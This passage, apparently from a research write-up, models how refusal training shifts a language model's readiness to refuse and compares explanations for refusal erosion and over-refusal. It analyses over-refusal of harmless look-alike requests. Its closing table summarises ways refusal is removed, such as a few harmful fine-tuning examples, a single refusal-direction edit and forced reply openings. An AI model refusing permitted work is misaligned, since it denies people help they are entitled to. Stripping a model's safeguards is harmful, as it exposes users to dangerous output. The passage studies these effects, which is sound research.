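In the formula used earlier, the log-odds of refusal are $b + w\,h(x)$, where $b$ is general readiness to refuse and $h(x)$ is the harm signal. Each refusal in the training data pushes $b$ up by $1-p$, and each answered harmless request pushes it down by $p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability of refusing that request. Kim and Kim's training set had 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions. If a base model initially refuses 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, the refusals push $b$ up by 133 in total and the ordinary instructions push it down by 31.

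Ordinary instructions do little to prevent over-refusal because the model already answers nearly all of them. A harmless look-alike that the model refuses half the time lowers $b$ by 0.5, about as much as 17 ordinary instructions. This could explain why look-alikes are so useful in refusal training, if $h$ separates them from harmful requests. It does not explain why training on specific reasons reduced over-refusal even though the set of requests was the same.

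Selective refusal should also be easier to learn than giving bad advice only in a narrow domain. Refusal training normally includes answers to harmless requests, which raise the loss of a model that refuses everything, and chat models already represent harm. Even without those answers, models do not always learn to refuse broadly. Barmina and colleagues saw over-refusal on XSTest fall after training on refusals alone.

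The methods from the medical experiment could test this properly. A researcher could train one model to refuse harmful requests with no limit on other changes, and another with a KL penalty on harmless requests that resemble them. If the model trained with the penalty needed larger weights, was more sensitive to noise and began to over-refuse once the penalty was removed, the argument would apply to refusal too.

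### Comparing the explanations

The distance result fits the idea that harmless data erodes refusal most when its prompts resemble harmful requests in the model's activations. General instructions probably resemble harmful requests more than exam questions do. Li and colleagues studied harmful training data, so the idea still needs to be tested on harmless data.

Erosion seems to need at least two explanations. Similarity to the training prompts would explain which data causes it, and a weaker link between recognising harm and refusing would explain what changes inside the model. Over-refusal most plausibly comes from the preference for broad solutions and a shortage of informative harmless examples. Elasticity adds the least, because other accounts explain most of the same results and make more specific predictions.

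| Explanation | Observations it predicts | Observations it does not predict |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training push | A few harmful examples quickly remove refusal; a model's own answers erode it less; inoculation reduces learning | Some harmless datasets erode refusal and others do not |
| Elasticity | Refusal is easy to remove; effects of pretraining last | A few hundred examples install refusal; maths data usually leaves it intact |
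| Broad solutions are easier than narrow ones | Narrow bad advice spreads; refusal spreads to harmless requests | Refusals with specific reasons cause less over-refusal |
| Similarity to the training prompts | Misalignment is strongest near the training data; probably, general instructions erode refusal more than exam questions | Maths problems eroded refusal in OLMo-2-13B but not in six other models |
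| Persona selection | Personas shift refusal; helpful-only models express regret about harmful answers | Stories about other people give the Assistant arbitrary quirks |
| One main refusal direction | A single edit suppresses refusal in many languages | Different kinds of refusal can respond differently to the same edit |
| Weaker link between recognising harm and refusing | Probes still detect harm after refusal has eroded | New refusals spread to harmless requests |
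| Shallow changes to the first few tokens | A forced opening can start or prevent a refusal; harmful examples remove refusal within a few steps | Medical exam questions change how replies begin but leave refusal intact |
| Shared circuits | Refusal spreads between tasks in toy models trained on an even mix | Harmless instructions erode refusal in chat models |
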